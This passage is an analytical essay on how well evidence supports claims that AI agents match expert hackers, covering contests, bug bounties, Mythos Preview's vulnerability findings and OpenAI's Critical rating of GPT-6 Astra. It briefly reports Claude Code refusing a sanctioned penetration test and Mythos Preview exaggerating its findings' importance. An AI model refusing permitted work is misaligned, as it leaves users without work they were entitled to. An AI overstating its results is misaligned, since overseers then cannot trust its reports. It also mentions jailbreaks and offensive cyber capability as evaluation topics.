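The study's best-known cost comparison, $18 an hour for an agent and $60 for a professional, uses the GPT-5 version of the agent, which beat only half the professionals. The version that came second cost $59 an hour, about the same as a professional on an average salary. That was still less than the people in the study were paid, since their $2,000 fee came to as much as $200 an hour.

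The scaffold made a large difference too. GPT-5 outscored five professionals when it ran in ARTEMIS, two when it ran in Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent, and none when it ran in a simpler scaffold called CyAgent. Codex stopped after less than 20 minutes, although it could have continued for hours. Claude Code refused the task, even though ARTEMIS used one of the same models without any refusals. If the researchers had tested only the existing scaffolds, they would have concluded that AI agents were worse than nearly all professionals.

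The study is good evidence that the best agents of 2025 could compete with working penetration testers in a ten-hour search for flaws in a large network, but weak evidence of their exact rank. If the ten professionals were a random sample, an agent that beat nine of them could be anywhere from about the 55th percentile of the profession to above the 99th. Each version of ARTEMIS ran only once, so we don't know how much its result would vary between runs. The winning professional had also done a lot of reconnaissance before the official start.

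The study is even weaker evidence about top experts, because the flaws were mostly simple ones such as default passwords and outdated software. The researchers rated how hard each flaw was to detect on a scale from 1 to 10, and no valid finding scored above 6. Someone who can break into a fully updated browser had little chance to use that skill. Ten hours is also short for a job that usually takes one to two weeks. The university's IT staff knew about the test and let through suspicious actions they would normally have blocked.

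The models have improved greatly since then. ARTEMIS with GPT-5 solved 48.6% of the Cybench challenges, and a few months later Claude Mythos Preview solved every one it attempted. A current model would probably do much better on the same network, but we can't tell whether it would beat the strongest professional until somebody repeats the study.

### Public hacking competitions in 2025

Petrov and Volkov, of the non-profit Palisade Research, tested AI agents in two capture-the-flag (CTF) competitions for *Evaluating AI Cyber Capabilities with Crowdsourced Elicitation* (2025). They opened the contests to anyone's AI agent and offered prizes, hoping that outside developers would elicit more capability from the models than a single laboratory could. The first contest, AI vs. Humans, had about 400 teams and lasted 48 hours. Several agents solved 19 of the 20 challenges, and the best finished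 in the top 5%.

The second contest, Cyber Apocalypse, was much larger and harder. The best agent, built with a scaffold called CAI, solved 20 of 62 challenges and came 859th. Petrov and Volkov reported that this was in the top 10% of about 8,000 teams, but only in the top 21% of teams that had solved at least one challenge. The last row of the table is hypothetical and shows how the percentage would change again if only the more serious teams counted.

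| Teams counted | Number of teams | What 859th place means |
|---|---|---|
| All that registered | 8,129 | Top 11% |
| Those that solved at least one challenge | About 4,000 | Top 21% |
| Those that solved at least ten (invented) | 1,500 | Top 57% |

The agent's performance is the same in every row. Registering takes a minute, and many people who register never start or give up after looking at the first puzzle, so including them inflates the agent's ranking. Teams that solved something are a better comparison group, but they still include beginners who solved one easy puzzle. To support a claim about experts, organisers would need to know who was on each team and how long they worked, which open contests rarely record.

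An agent's rank also depends on when someone checks the scoreboard. *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (Mayoral-Vilches, Rass and colleagues, 2026), a paper by CAI's developers, lists CAI's result in Cyber Apocalypse as a "#22 peak". That can be consistent with a lower final rank, since an agent that quickly solves the easy challenges may be ahead of most competitors for a few hours and then fall behind as people work through the harder ones. A claim about the contest should therefore use the final position.

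In 2025, Anthropic also entered Claude in contests designed for people. The company reports that Claude finished in the top 3% of picoCTF, a contest for students, but solved no challenges in PlaidCTF or the qualifying round for the DEF CON final, which attract some of the strongest teams in the world. A high percentile is therefore very little evidence of expert parity unless we know how skilled the other competitors were.

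These results support the claim that the best agents of early 2025 matched good amateur teams on short puzzles. Petrov and Volkov estimated that agents could reliably solve challenges that took a typical participant up to about an hour. Claude's failures at PlaidCTF and DEF CON are direct evidence that it did not yet match elite teams.

By November 2025, agents had come closer to the top. *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes NeuroGrid, a contest in which the training company Hack The Box gave the same 36 challenges to teams with and without AI. Teams with AI solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of the others across the whole field, but at only 1.69 times the rate among the top 5% of teams. The best teams with AI were also three to four times as fast, but the only team to solve all 36 challenges was human, and the best team with AI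 solved 32.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues say that CAI came first at NeuroGrid, with 41 of 45 flags and a $50,000 prize. CAI was probably first among the AI entrants, not first overall, which would be consistent with the human team's victory. The four missed flags also fit with missing four of the 36 challenges, since some challenges can have several flags. A reader who saw only "#1" could easily conclude that an agent had beaten every human team.

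NeuroGrid supports a claim about how AI compares with the average team that entered, but the best human team still solved four more challenges than the AI. It is hard to judge how far ahead that team was from this difference in one contest.

### Where people were faster than CAI

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also summarize an earlier comparison between CAI and "human experts" on 54 CTF challenges. They report that CAI was 11 times as fast overall and cost $109, compared with $17,218 for the people. People were faster in two categories, binary exploitation and cryptography. In binary exploitation, which means using errors in a compiled program to take control of it, people needed 21.5 hours in total and CAI needed 27.6. In cryptography, people took about an hour and a quarter and CAI took more than two and a half hours.

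They suggest that these categories demand creativity and mathematical insight, which models lacked. That may have been true at the time, but in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had a perfect average on Irregular's vulnerability research challenges, which include cryptography and exploit writing. The finding is therefore not good evidence about current models.

The elevenfold advantage deserves even more caution. The table gives the total time for each level of difficulty, converted to hours.

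| Difficulty | CAI | People |
|---|---|---|
| Very easy | 0.3 | 236.9 |
| Easy | 7.4 | 7.2 |
| Medium | 8.3 | 98.3 |
| Hard | 10.5 | 9.6 |
| Insane | 4.8 | 3.1 |
| *Total* | 31.3 | 355.0 |

According to these figures, people spent nearly ten days on the very easy challenges and three hours on the hardest ones. Differences in the number of challenges at each level could explain some of this, but hardly all of it. More likely, the recorded times include hours when people were asleep or doing other things. The total for robotics is exactly 84 hours, or three and a half days, which looks like an estimate or a deadline rather than measured working time. The cost comparison charges $48.54 for each of these hours, so it would also include time when people weren't working.

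Without the "very easy" and "medium" challenges, people took 19.9 hours and CAI took 22.7. So the claim that CAI was much faster than experts depends on two of the five levels, including the one where the human times are hardest to believe. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also don't say how many people took part or how skilled they were. At most, the comparison shows that an agent from 2025 worked at about the same speed as unspecified people on the other three levels.

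### What bug-bounty rankings reward

In June 2025, the security company XBOW announced that its AI system ranked first on the US leaderboard of HackerOne, a large bug-bounty platform. News reports often shortened this to say that the top hacker in the United States was now an AI.

The evidence is strong in that the targets were companies' live systems, nobody had planted the flaws, and the companies decided whether the reports were valid. XBOW said its system had submitted nearly 1,060 reports. About 130 had led to fixes by then, and companies had accepted another 303. More than 450 were duplicates, not serious enough to need action, or not applicable, and most of the rest were awaiting a decision. XBOW's staff reviewed the reports before sending them, so the ranking reflects their work as well as the system's, and it doesn't show how many false reports the system would have sent without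 that review.

HackerOne's points depend mainly on how many valid reports someone submits, with extra points for unusually large rewards. In any scheme of this kind, volume can outweigh difficulty. For example, Lin and colleagues used severity weights of 8 points for a critical flaw and 3 for a medium one. With those weights, a system that reports 100 medium flaws gets 300 points, while a researcher who reports 30 critical flaws gets 240. The system would rank higher even if it couldn't have found any of the critical flaws.

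Leaderboards also don't divide points by the time spent earning them. A person may spend ten hours a week looking for flaws after work, while a company can run many copies of its system day and night.

Besides the experts who work in secret, the comparison leaves out many who look for flaws in their employer's products, or who specialise in browsers and phones, whose makers often run their own reward programmes. The US leaderboard also left out everyone outside the country. First place on it is strong evidence that XBOW's system could produce more accepted reports than any US participant in that period, but not that it was more skilled than the best of them, let alone people who had never joined the platform.

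### Contests in 2026

AI agents are now so common in competitions that elite teams working without them are hard to find. In Hack The Box's *2026 Global Cyber Skills Benchmark*, 17 of the top 25 teams had registered an agent, compared with 33 of the top 100. Strong teams may have been quicker to adopt agents, so this doesn't show that the agents made them strong. Pogorelec reports that agents held 2.7% of the accounts and earned 4.6% of the points, or 1.7 times their share of the accounts. Counting only active accounts would change that ratio, because many of the agents never did anything and many human accounts may have been inactive too.

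The number of teams that solved every challenge rose from three in 2025 to fifteen in 2026. AI may have contributed, but the challenges and the teams also changed, and Hack The Box's data don't show how much each of these mattered.

The exploit contest Pwn2Own has changed in the same way. Trend Micro, whose Zero Day Initiative runs the contest, found that most contestants in Berlin in May 2026 used AI agents to choose where to look, find flaws and develop exploits. Only a few teams worked entirely without AI. The winning exploits therefore can't serve as a baseline for unaided people or as results for AI models working alone.

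Prize money at the Pwn2Own hacking contests is another example of how much a result depends on what one counts. SecurityWeek's *Hackers Earn $1.3 Million at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026) reports that contestants earned $1,298,250 for 47 vulnerabilities. *TrendAI Zero Day Initiative awards over $1,2m at Pwn2Own* (Gibson, 2026) reports that contestants in Ireland earned $1,262,000 for 98 vulnerabilities in October. The Irish contestants found about twice as many flaws, but the average reward per flaw fell from about $27,600 to $12,900. The two counts measure different things, because the Berlin targets included Windows and VMware, while the Irish ones included printers and smart-home devices.

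In Berlin, two teams, Devcore and StarLabs SG, together won nearly $750,000, more than half of the prize money. One attack earned Devcore $200,000. When winnings are this concentrated, a model could easily outperform the average contestant and still be far behind the best. To show that a model matches these teams, its developer could enter it alone against the same products, under the same rules and with the same preparation time.

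An AI agent competed against elite teams in July 2026 at Codegate, an international CTF contest in Seoul. 김 (2026), in *KAIST AI해커 7위...수시로 순위 변경*, an article for ZDNet Korea, reports that the agent, from the university KAIST, played in the 24-hour final without human help. Its opponents were the previous year's champions and the 19 best teams from the qualifying round. The agent was 18th after an hour and 7th after four hours, and briefly ranked higher.

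The AI entrant in the hacking contest finished 18th of 21, according to 유 (2026), in *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직*, a report for the Korean site Newsway. It therefore beat three of the 20 human teams, or 15%.

The same performance would look much better against a wider field. The qualifying round had 3,333 participants, which would make about 830 teams of four. If every team that failed to qualify was also weaker than the agent, 18th place would be in the top 2% or 3%. This is only an illustration, because the agent doesn't appear to have played in the qualifying round. But it shows how a developer could describe the result as "top 3%" and a sceptic could describe it as "bottom fifth", with both figures accurate.

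The scoring also affected the agent's position. Each challenge lost value as more teams solved it, so a team could earn more points from one puzzle that nobody else solved than from several that everyone solved. This works well for identifying the best team, but the ranking doesn't show what share of the challenges the agent could solve. The organisers also said that many teams held back answers early on to check them, which would have made the agent's early position look better than it was.

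The human teams used AI tools too. The Newsway report attributes victory largely to how well teams combined several AI models, although it also quotes the view that AI cannot yet surpass people's strategy and judgement on complex problems. The final is therefore evidence that this agent did not match elite teams with their own AI tools, but it doesn't show whether the agent would have beaten the same people without those tools.

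The forum that organises Codegate also developed the agent, jointly with KAIST, according to *국제해킹방어대회 '코드게이트', 23일 코엑스서 개최* (정, 2026), a preview for the news agency Newspim. This could have given the agent an advantage, but a separate security company wrote all the challenges, and the agent would presumably have placed higher than 18th if the organiser had rigged the contest.

Codegate is the strongest of these contests as a test against top experts because its opponents had qualified by measured performance. However, its result comes from one run of one agent, and the contest took place before OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra. The simplest way to find out how newer models would have done is to run them, under the original time limit, on Codegate challenges whose solutions they could not have seen, and insert their scores into the final ranking.

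## What evidence can be used when no experts have been tested?

Many of the strongest claims about AI models' hacking ability have no human score to compare against, because only the model attempted the work. Developers instead cite flaws that the model found in real software and the opinions of specialists who used it. For other professions, developers have also asked people to compare a model's finished work with a professional's without knowing which was which.

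### What Mythos Preview found

By April 2026, Carlini and colleagues had used Claude Mythos Preview to find, by their estimate, thousands of serious vulnerabilities. Besides the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, the best known is a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system. It let anyone on the internet take full control of a server running a common file-sharing service. The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, ways to gain administrator access to a web application without a password, and mistakes in cryptography libraries that would let an attacker forge certificates. On Linux, it combined up to four flaws to give an ordinary user full control of the machine.

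For the search, people wrote the scaffold and a short prompt, and in almost every case gave no further help. They helped more with web browsers, where the model built the first stage of an exploit by itself and the researchers then worked with it to make the attack more serious. People also did much of the checking. Software that detects memory errors could confirm many of the flaws automatically, but outside contractors examined the most severe ones before Anthropic reported them.

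More than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched in April, so Anthropic couldn't safely describe them. For some, it published a hash, a short code calculated from a document. If Anthropic later releases a document that produces the same code, readers will know that it already had that document in April. Until then, as Carlini and colleagues acknowledge, readers can't use the code to verify anything about what the document contains.

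A confirmed discovery shows that the model can find such a flaw with a given scaffold and budget. The search of OpenBSD cost just under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. At $150 an hour, that amount would buy about 133 hours of an expert's time. To claim parity, a developer would need to know what a good researcher finds in OpenBSD in 133 hours, and nobody has measured that.

### The missing denominator

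A discovery proves that a model can do something, but to say how often it can, we also need the number of attempts, targets and false reports. For example, Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known Linux flaws. The model picked 40 that looked exploitable, and more than half of its attempts on those succeeded, which is perhaps little more than 20% of the whole list. The researchers then chose two of the exploits to describe in detail because those two best showed what the model could do.

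They also reported failures, which are just as informative. After several thousand scans of Linux, the model had found flaws that an attacker could trigger from another computer, but it couldn't turn any of them into a working remote attack.

Critics soon asked for figures that Anthropic had not published. In Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, Bruce Schneier and David Lie called the published examples a "highlight reel" and asked how often the model had flagged sound code. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objected that Anthropic gave no false-positive rate and no comparison with existing security tools. flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos* pointed out that the 244-page system card gave no count of the zero-days the model had found.

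Anthropic didn't mention these critics in its May update on Project Glasswing, but it supplied some of the figures. Reviewers, nearly all from outside firms, had assessed 1,752 candidate flaws in open-source software that the model had rated high or critical. They judged 90.6% to be real and 62.4% to be high or critical. Anthropic's public dashboard (2026) shows that by 2 November outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of 37,966 candidate flaws and confirmed 94.2% of those reviewed as real.

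These high rates cover only the reviewed findings, while Schneier and Lie asked about the unfiltered output. The reviewed findings aren't a random sample, because Anthropic prioritizes the most serious ones. If only half of the other 31,590 candidates were real, the overall rate would be 57%. The November figures also combine several Claude models. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), a finding counts as real even if someone had already reported it or the maintainers don't intend to fix it.

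Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) found it odd that almost none of the reported flaws had been patched, and criticised Anthropic for withholding the details. Anthropic had blamed the short time since the reports and the workload of maintainers, some of whom had asked it to slow down. By November, maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087 reported flaws, or 12%. A low patch rate is weak evidence against the findings if volunteers can't keep up with them, but it also means that the people who know the software best have confirmed relatively few of them.

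In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) questioned whether over 90% of the findings could be real, noting that Anthropic's public ledger listed 245 withdrawn findings and only 202 fixed ones. But a withdrawn finding isn't necessarily a false alarm, because Anthropic also withdraws an entry when it edits the details or learns that the flaw was already known.

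Garrity's comparison of severity ratings is more damaging. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. In April, Anthropic had reported that its contractors agreed exactly with Claude's rating in 89% of 198 cases. The May figures were already less favourable, with only 69% of the flaws that proved real keeping a high or critical rating. The first 198 cases seem to have made Claude's severity ratings look more accurate than they were.

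The clearest independent check comes from curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, described Mythos Preview's scan of curl in *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), on his blog, daniel.haxx.se. The model reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, curl's security team accepted one, of low severity, and judged that three were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug. The model also reported about twenty bugs that it didn't classify as vulnerabilities, and Stenberg found hardly any mistakes among those.

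Curl also gives some indication of what the model missed. According to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* (2026), the next release fixed 18 vulnerabilities, including one that had been in the code since 2001. Most of them were found after the scan, some with a rival AI system from the security company Aisle.

The table shows how much the model's record changes with the denominator. The Firefox attempts come from the system card, and nearly every success used the same two bugs.

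| Question | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| How many attempts at a Firefox exploit worked? | 181 of 250 | 72% |
| How many reviewed findings, from all Claude models, were real flaws? | 6,009 of 6,376 | 94% |
| How many "confirmed" flaws in curl were real? | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| How many of the flaws fixed in curl's next release had the scan found? | At most 1 of 18 | 6% |

The curl figures come from one scan of one unusually well-checked program, so they aren't typical either. Tenable's *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that the same prompt produced different numbers of findings from run to run. A second scan of curl might therefore have found more. Human researchers also miss flaws and send false reports. To compare them with the model, testers would need to calculate the same rates for people who had examined the same code.

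### Does the age of a flaw show superhuman skill?

Carlini and colleagues say that every person and automated tool that had examined FFmpeg since 2010 missed the flaw that Mythos Preview found. A flaw can survive for decades because nobody looked carefully at the code containing it, so the discovery doesn't show that the model can find flaws that people can't.

Suppose that each competent reviewer who reads the faulty code has an independent 10% chance of noticing the flaw. The chance that all *n* reviewers miss it is

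> 0.9ⁿ

The flaw survives three reviewers 73% of the time, twenty reviewers 12% of the time, and fifty reviewers about 0.5% of the time. Old flaws are therefore strong evidence of difficulty only if many people have studied the code. Even then, a large program may have started with a thousand such flaws, of which about 120 would survive twenty reviewers. Someone who found one of these might be no better than the twenty reviewers who missed it.

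The FreeBSD flaw seems to have survived because FreeBSD never applied an existing fix. According to flyingpenguin (2026), the flaw came from University of Michigan code that MIT fixed in 2007, and FreeBSD copied the unfixed version in 2008. flyingpenguin argues that Mythos Preview simply recalled the old fix from its training data. That is possible, but the fix being public doesn't show that the model used it, and the model still had to build the attack. If this history is right, though, it weakens the argument that a model can't have memorised a zero-day, because one program's maintainers may be unaware of a flaw that another's know well.

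In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort of Aisle tested whether cheap models could recognise the celebrated flaws when given only the relevant code. All eight models he tried spotted the FreeBSD flaw, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens. The OpenBSD flaw was much harder, and only one of the eight worked out the full chain of errors behind it. Finding the OpenBSD flaw is therefore better evidence of skill, although both flaws had gone unnoticed for many years.

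Fort's test left out the search for the faulty code, which may be the hardest part. A model that calls all code vulnerable would also pass the test. When Fort later showed six of the models the corrected FreeBSD code, three times each, they recognised it as safe in only 6 of 18 runs. Suppose a program has 1,000 functions, one of them faulty, and a model flags the faulty one and two-thirds of the others. Its user would have 667 reports to check, only one of them correct. Ordinary code should cause fewer false alarms than a function that closely resembles a faulty one, but the example shows why recognising a flaw in an isolated function is much easier than finding it in a whole program.

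Carlini and colleagues attribute part of the model's success to scale. The model can examine every important file, including those that people skip because they assume somebody has already checked them. This may make the model more useful than an expert without making it more skilled. To compare skill separately, testers could give the same files to experts who hadn't heard of the discoveries, and spend as much on the experts' time for each file as the model's runs cost.

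### Finding flaws and exploiting them

For exploit development, Epoch AI's June 2026 analysis combined about fifteen tests into one index. It estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months) and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). This is good evidence of a jump in ability, though its size is uncertain. However, the index compares models only with one another, so a model seven months ahead of the trend could still be far below the best exploit writers or already above them.

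The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Epoch AI knew of no test of this skill that still had room for higher scores, so it relied on records of published vulnerabilities and reports from companies that had used Mythos Preview. The rise in published vulnerabilities may partly reflect Project Glasswing's funding. Results from curl also support this doubt, because other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes there before Mythos Preview found its single vulnerability.

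Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was perhaps as good as an elite security researcher at finding flaws, but that earlier models were already very good at this. It thought the main improvements were fewer false reports and better judgement of severity. Garrity's later figures are evidence against the claim about severity. The comparison with an elite researcher is the least certain part of the conclusion, because no researcher took any of the tests.

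*Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026) describes a separate assessment by XBOW, which found a similar mixture. Ten of the company's experts tried Mythos Preview on various kinds of work. They also ran it on web applications with known flaws, giving it up to 80 actions to find a flaw and prove that an attack worked. The model missed 42% fewer flaws than Claude Opus 4.6, or 55% fewer if both models could read the source code. It was especially good at reading code, and also did well at reverse engineering.

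Mythos Preview was less impressive at judging what was safe to do. It was right 77.8% of the time when XBOW asked whether particular commands could harm a website, compared with 81.2% for the older Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview also tended to follow the wording of a rule but miss its purpose, and it exaggerated the practical importance of its findings. At equal cost, giving another model more time was often better.

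Anthropic quoted XBOW's praise in its May update but not these reservations. XBOW has its own interest in the result. It sells a system that lets models interact safely with live websites, and Ziegler concluded that such access often matters more than the source code. The assessment is still useful for comparing models, but it can't show whether Mythos Preview matches security professionals, because the ten experts judged the model's work rather than attempting the tasks themselves.

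### What can specialists learn by watching a model?

Specialists can notice things that a score leaves out, such as whether an exploit is original, whether the model wasted hours on a hopeless idea, and whether it succeeded mainly because of a hint from the operator. But it is difficult to infer the model's rank among experts from these observations. Burgman and colleagues found that specialists rank one another poorly, and there is little reason to expect them to rank a model more reliably.

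Showing that elite experts could have produced a model's results doesn't show that the model is as good as they are. After Mythos Preview helped find 271 flaws in Firefox, SecurityWeek quoted the browser's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, as saying that an elite human researcher could have found any of them. Epoch AI summarised Mozilla's view as saying that the model was as good as elite researchers, but Holley's statement doesn't imply that. To establish parity, Mozilla would also need to know whether the model could find the flaws that elite researchers find.

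The same caution applies to estimates of time. Carlini and colleagues report that the model took hours to write exploits that expert penetration testers said would have taken them weeks. The testers may be right, but they didn't try to write the exploits, and exploit writing may not be their speciality. A specialist in that kind of exploit might need only days.

The cloud company Cloudflare came closer to comparing a model with people. Its team found 2,000 bugs with Mythos Preview and judged the rate of false reports to be lower than that of human testers. Cloudflare had presumably read many reports from people, so its opinion deserves some weight. The comparison would be much stronger if Cloudflare published both rates and said who the testers were.

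OpenAI used specialists differently when it assessed GPT-6 Astra. In what OpenAI calls expert-led assessments, the model found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and built an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user administrator access. Partly because of these results, OpenAI placed the model at its Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

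A complete attack on an up-to-date browser is a stronger example of what a model can do than a long list of minor flaws. Few people can build one, and anyone choosing top experts for a human baseline would look for this kind of achievement. But OpenAI's announcement doesn't include the number of experts involved, the hours they spent, the number of failed attempts or the help they gave. "Expert-led" could mean that the experts chose the target and checked the result. It could also mean that they told the model which part of the browser to examine and stopped it when it went wrong. In that case, the result shows what an expert and a model can do together.

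OpenAI reports that during its automated test on 20 recent V8 flaws, the model found two zero-days and used them in an attack. This result depends less on the experts and makes it more plausible that the model could have done much of the browser work by itself, but it doesn't show how often the model would succeed.

A few brilliant exploits are stronger evidence of expertise when they come from a person than when they come from a model. A person has time for only a limited number of attempts, so someone who succeeds at several difficult ones is unlikely to have been merely lucky. A developer can run a model ten thousand times and publish the best result. It is therefore fair to ask the developer about failed attempts, even though nobody asks the winner of a hacking contest for a list of them. If readers knew the number of runs and their total cost, they could distinguish skill from luck.

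### Blind comparison of finished work

Specialists' opinions are more useful when the specialists compare a model's work with a person's without knowing which is which. The best-known example is GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in September 2025. It covers 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and engineers. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks based on their own work, such as a legal brief or a care plan, and supplied finished examples. Other professionals from the same occupation then compared those examples with the models' versions.

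In the first results, graders rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. By December 2025, OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2. Both models are now old, so these figures mainly illustrate how the method works.

A model can have a high percentage of "wins or ties" even when graders prefer the professional's work more often than the model's. For example, a model that wins 25% of comparisons, ties 35% and loses 40% scores 60%. Developers should therefore report wins, ties and losses separately.

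Graders also disagree. In GDPval, two human graders agreed 71% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they chose at random. Suppose that one piece of work is always truly better, and that each grader independently identifies it with the same probability. To agree 71% of the time, each grader would have to be right about 82% of the time. If a model's work were truly better in 20% of cases, these graders would prefer it in about 31%. Grading errors therefore move the result towards an even split, making a weak model look closer to parity and a strong model's lead look smaller.

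GDPval compares each model with the work of one professional per task. OpenAI called them top professionals when it announced GPT-5.2, but long experience doesn't make someone a top performer. Graders may also recognise a model's style, and then the comparison is no longer blind. They usually see only the finished document, so they may not notice an invented figure or a legal precedent that doesn't exist, whereas a client who relied on the work would eventually find out.

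A blind comparison requires people to do the same work as the model. For FrontierScience, a set of difficult science questions released in December 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not run a human baseline. Getting one would be hard because the 60 research questions come from such narrow areas of physics, chemistry and biology that testers would need a different group of specialists for almost every question. If five specialists spent four hours on each question, the baseline would take 1,200 hours of work from up to 300 people. To reduce the work, testers could start with ten randomly chosen questions, recruit five specialists for each, and compare the model with them on those questions alone.

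## How should claims of expert-level ability affect decisions to release a model?

Recruiting hundreds of specialists for a human baseline can take months, but a developer with a finished model has to decide fairly soon whether and how to release it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published rules for this decision. The rules set release thresholds, levels of capability at which a developer must add stronger safeguards or hold the model back. Some of these thresholds refer to human experts, but OpenAI's thresholds for hacking do not.

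### How OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for hacking ability, called High and Critical. A model reaches High if it makes existing kinds of attack much easier to carry out in large numbers. It reaches Critical if it meets at least one of these conditions:

- Without human help, it can find zero-days of all levels of severity in many well-defended critical systems and write working exploits for them.
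- Given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out a complete, novel attack on well-defended targets.

Neither condition includes a human baseline. A model that met either one would be Critical no matter how many people could do the same, so OpenAI can apply the rule without testing any experts. But it does have to decide how many systems count as "many" and which count as "hardened", because the definition doesn't specify either.

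The first public sign of a Critical model came on 7 August, when OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, an unreleased model. While still testing the model, OpenAI tightened security, paused work with the model that didn't meet the new controls, and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI concluded that the model met the Critical threshold. It released GPT-6 Astra two days later, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it the company's first Critical model. At first, only a small group of testers could use its most advanced hacking abilities.

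The evidence for the rating is strong on the model's skill but covers few systems. OpenAI's main evidence about hardened software is its expert-led assessment of a browser and an operating system. OpenAI explains in the system card that the experts could only supervise for safety and check the results, not suggest ideas. The model's first successful attack on the browser took 29 hours, on a version that lacked some of the usual protections, and the model needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. In its own tests, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

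Two products are a small sample of "many" critical systems, so the rating depends partly on a judgement that the model would succeed against others. OpenAI's framework allows this kind of judgement. AISI later found that the model solved Zero Energy in every completed run. This supports the claim that the model can carry out a complete attack from a general goal, although nobody was defending that network.

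### Expert scores as a warning sign in biology

OpenAI uses human baselines in biology. A model reaches the High threshold there if it meaningfully helps "novices" (people with a basic technical background) create a known biological or chemical threat. Testing this directly would require long laboratory studies, so OpenAI first uses four quicker tests with preset indicative thresholds. The company's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, then reviews the results and can ask for more evidence.

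Each threshold is the experts' 80th-percentile score, except on the practical-knowledge test, which uses their consensus score. The table shows how GPT-6 Astra's results change when refusals are counted as successes.

| Test | Indicative threshold | Score | Score with refusals counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
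| Practical knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The last column is needed because OpenAI trains its models to refuse dangerous requests. A refusal normally earns no marks, even if the model knows the answer, and someone may later find a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around refusals. OpenAI therefore treats the adjusted score as an upper limit on what the model can do.

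This adjustment changes the outcome of only the practical-knowledge test. Judging from the scores, the model answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly and refused or sidestepped another 16. SecureBio instead leaves refused questions out of the total, which would give the model 38 out of 44, or 86%, still above the 80% threshold. The model fails only if refusals count as wrong answers.

Developers can also test a version of the model that they have trained not to refuse, as OpenAI did for its more advanced biology tests. This is better than an adjustment because it measures what the model would answer instead of assuming it. But the extra training changes the model in other ways. On one test of protein function, the version without refusals scored 0.35, compared with 0.40 for the ordinary version.

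GPT-6 Astra passed three of the four indicative thresholds, so as a precaution OpenAI decided to treat it as High. The company added that laboratory studies might change this conclusion and that two of the tests the model passed may be saturated. The model's failure on the fourth test, ProtocolQA Open-Ended, is also weak evidence of safety. If the test's 108 questions are a random sample of such questions, the 95% interval for the model's refusal-adjusted score is about 36% to 55%, which just includes the 54% threshold.

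A precaution can easily be repeated as a finding. The biology part of the system card says OpenAI is "treating" GPT-6 Astra as High, but the summary a few paragraphs earlier says the company "determined" that the model reaches that level. The decision about safeguards is the same either way. However, the evidence supports only "treating", so a journalist who read the summary would report something OpenAI hadn't shown.

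These tests also compare the model with experts, while the threshold they are used for concerns novices. A model that troubleshoots experiments better than most virologists might replace an adviser whom a novice could never recruit. But a novice might also gain a lot from a much weaker adviser, or fail even with an excellent one. So there is no reason to assume that novices become dangerous when a model reaches the experts' 80th percentile.

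For the higher, Critical threshold in biology, OpenAI used internal discussion and advice from outside experts to decide what test scores would be worrying, rather than using experts' own scores. It surveyed 14 of these outside experts for three of the four tests. In one test, the model predicts how well variants of a virus used in gene therapy will assemble. The indicative threshold is 0.600, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.528, and a simple method based on a freely available protein model scores 0.288. OpenAI calls these thresholds preliminary, but it did at least ask experts about danger directly, instead of assuming that a model becomes dangerous when it matches their scores.

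### Thresholds that refer to people

Some release thresholds refer to human ability, mostly those for AI research and for weapons that only a few specialists could develop. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has two such thresholds, and OpenAI has two for AI research.

| Developer and area | What the model must be able to do |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, AI research (High) | Help as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant |
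| OpenAI, AI research (Critical) | Work as a "superhuman research-scientist agent", or produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |
| Anthropic, new chemical or biological weapons | Replace one of the "world-leading specialists" a well-funded team would otherwise need, of whom there may be only hundreds |
| Anthropic, AI research | Replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a comparable cost, or double the pace of AI progress |

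Each of these concerns whether a model can replace people or have the same effect as they do, which is much harder to measure than performance on set tasks. OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Astra was below High in AI research. In one test, the model solved 78% of 41 real bugs that had taken the company's experienced researchers hours or days to fix, a score still below the indicative threshold. The test can't show how the model compares with those researchers, because it includes only bugs that they eventually solved.

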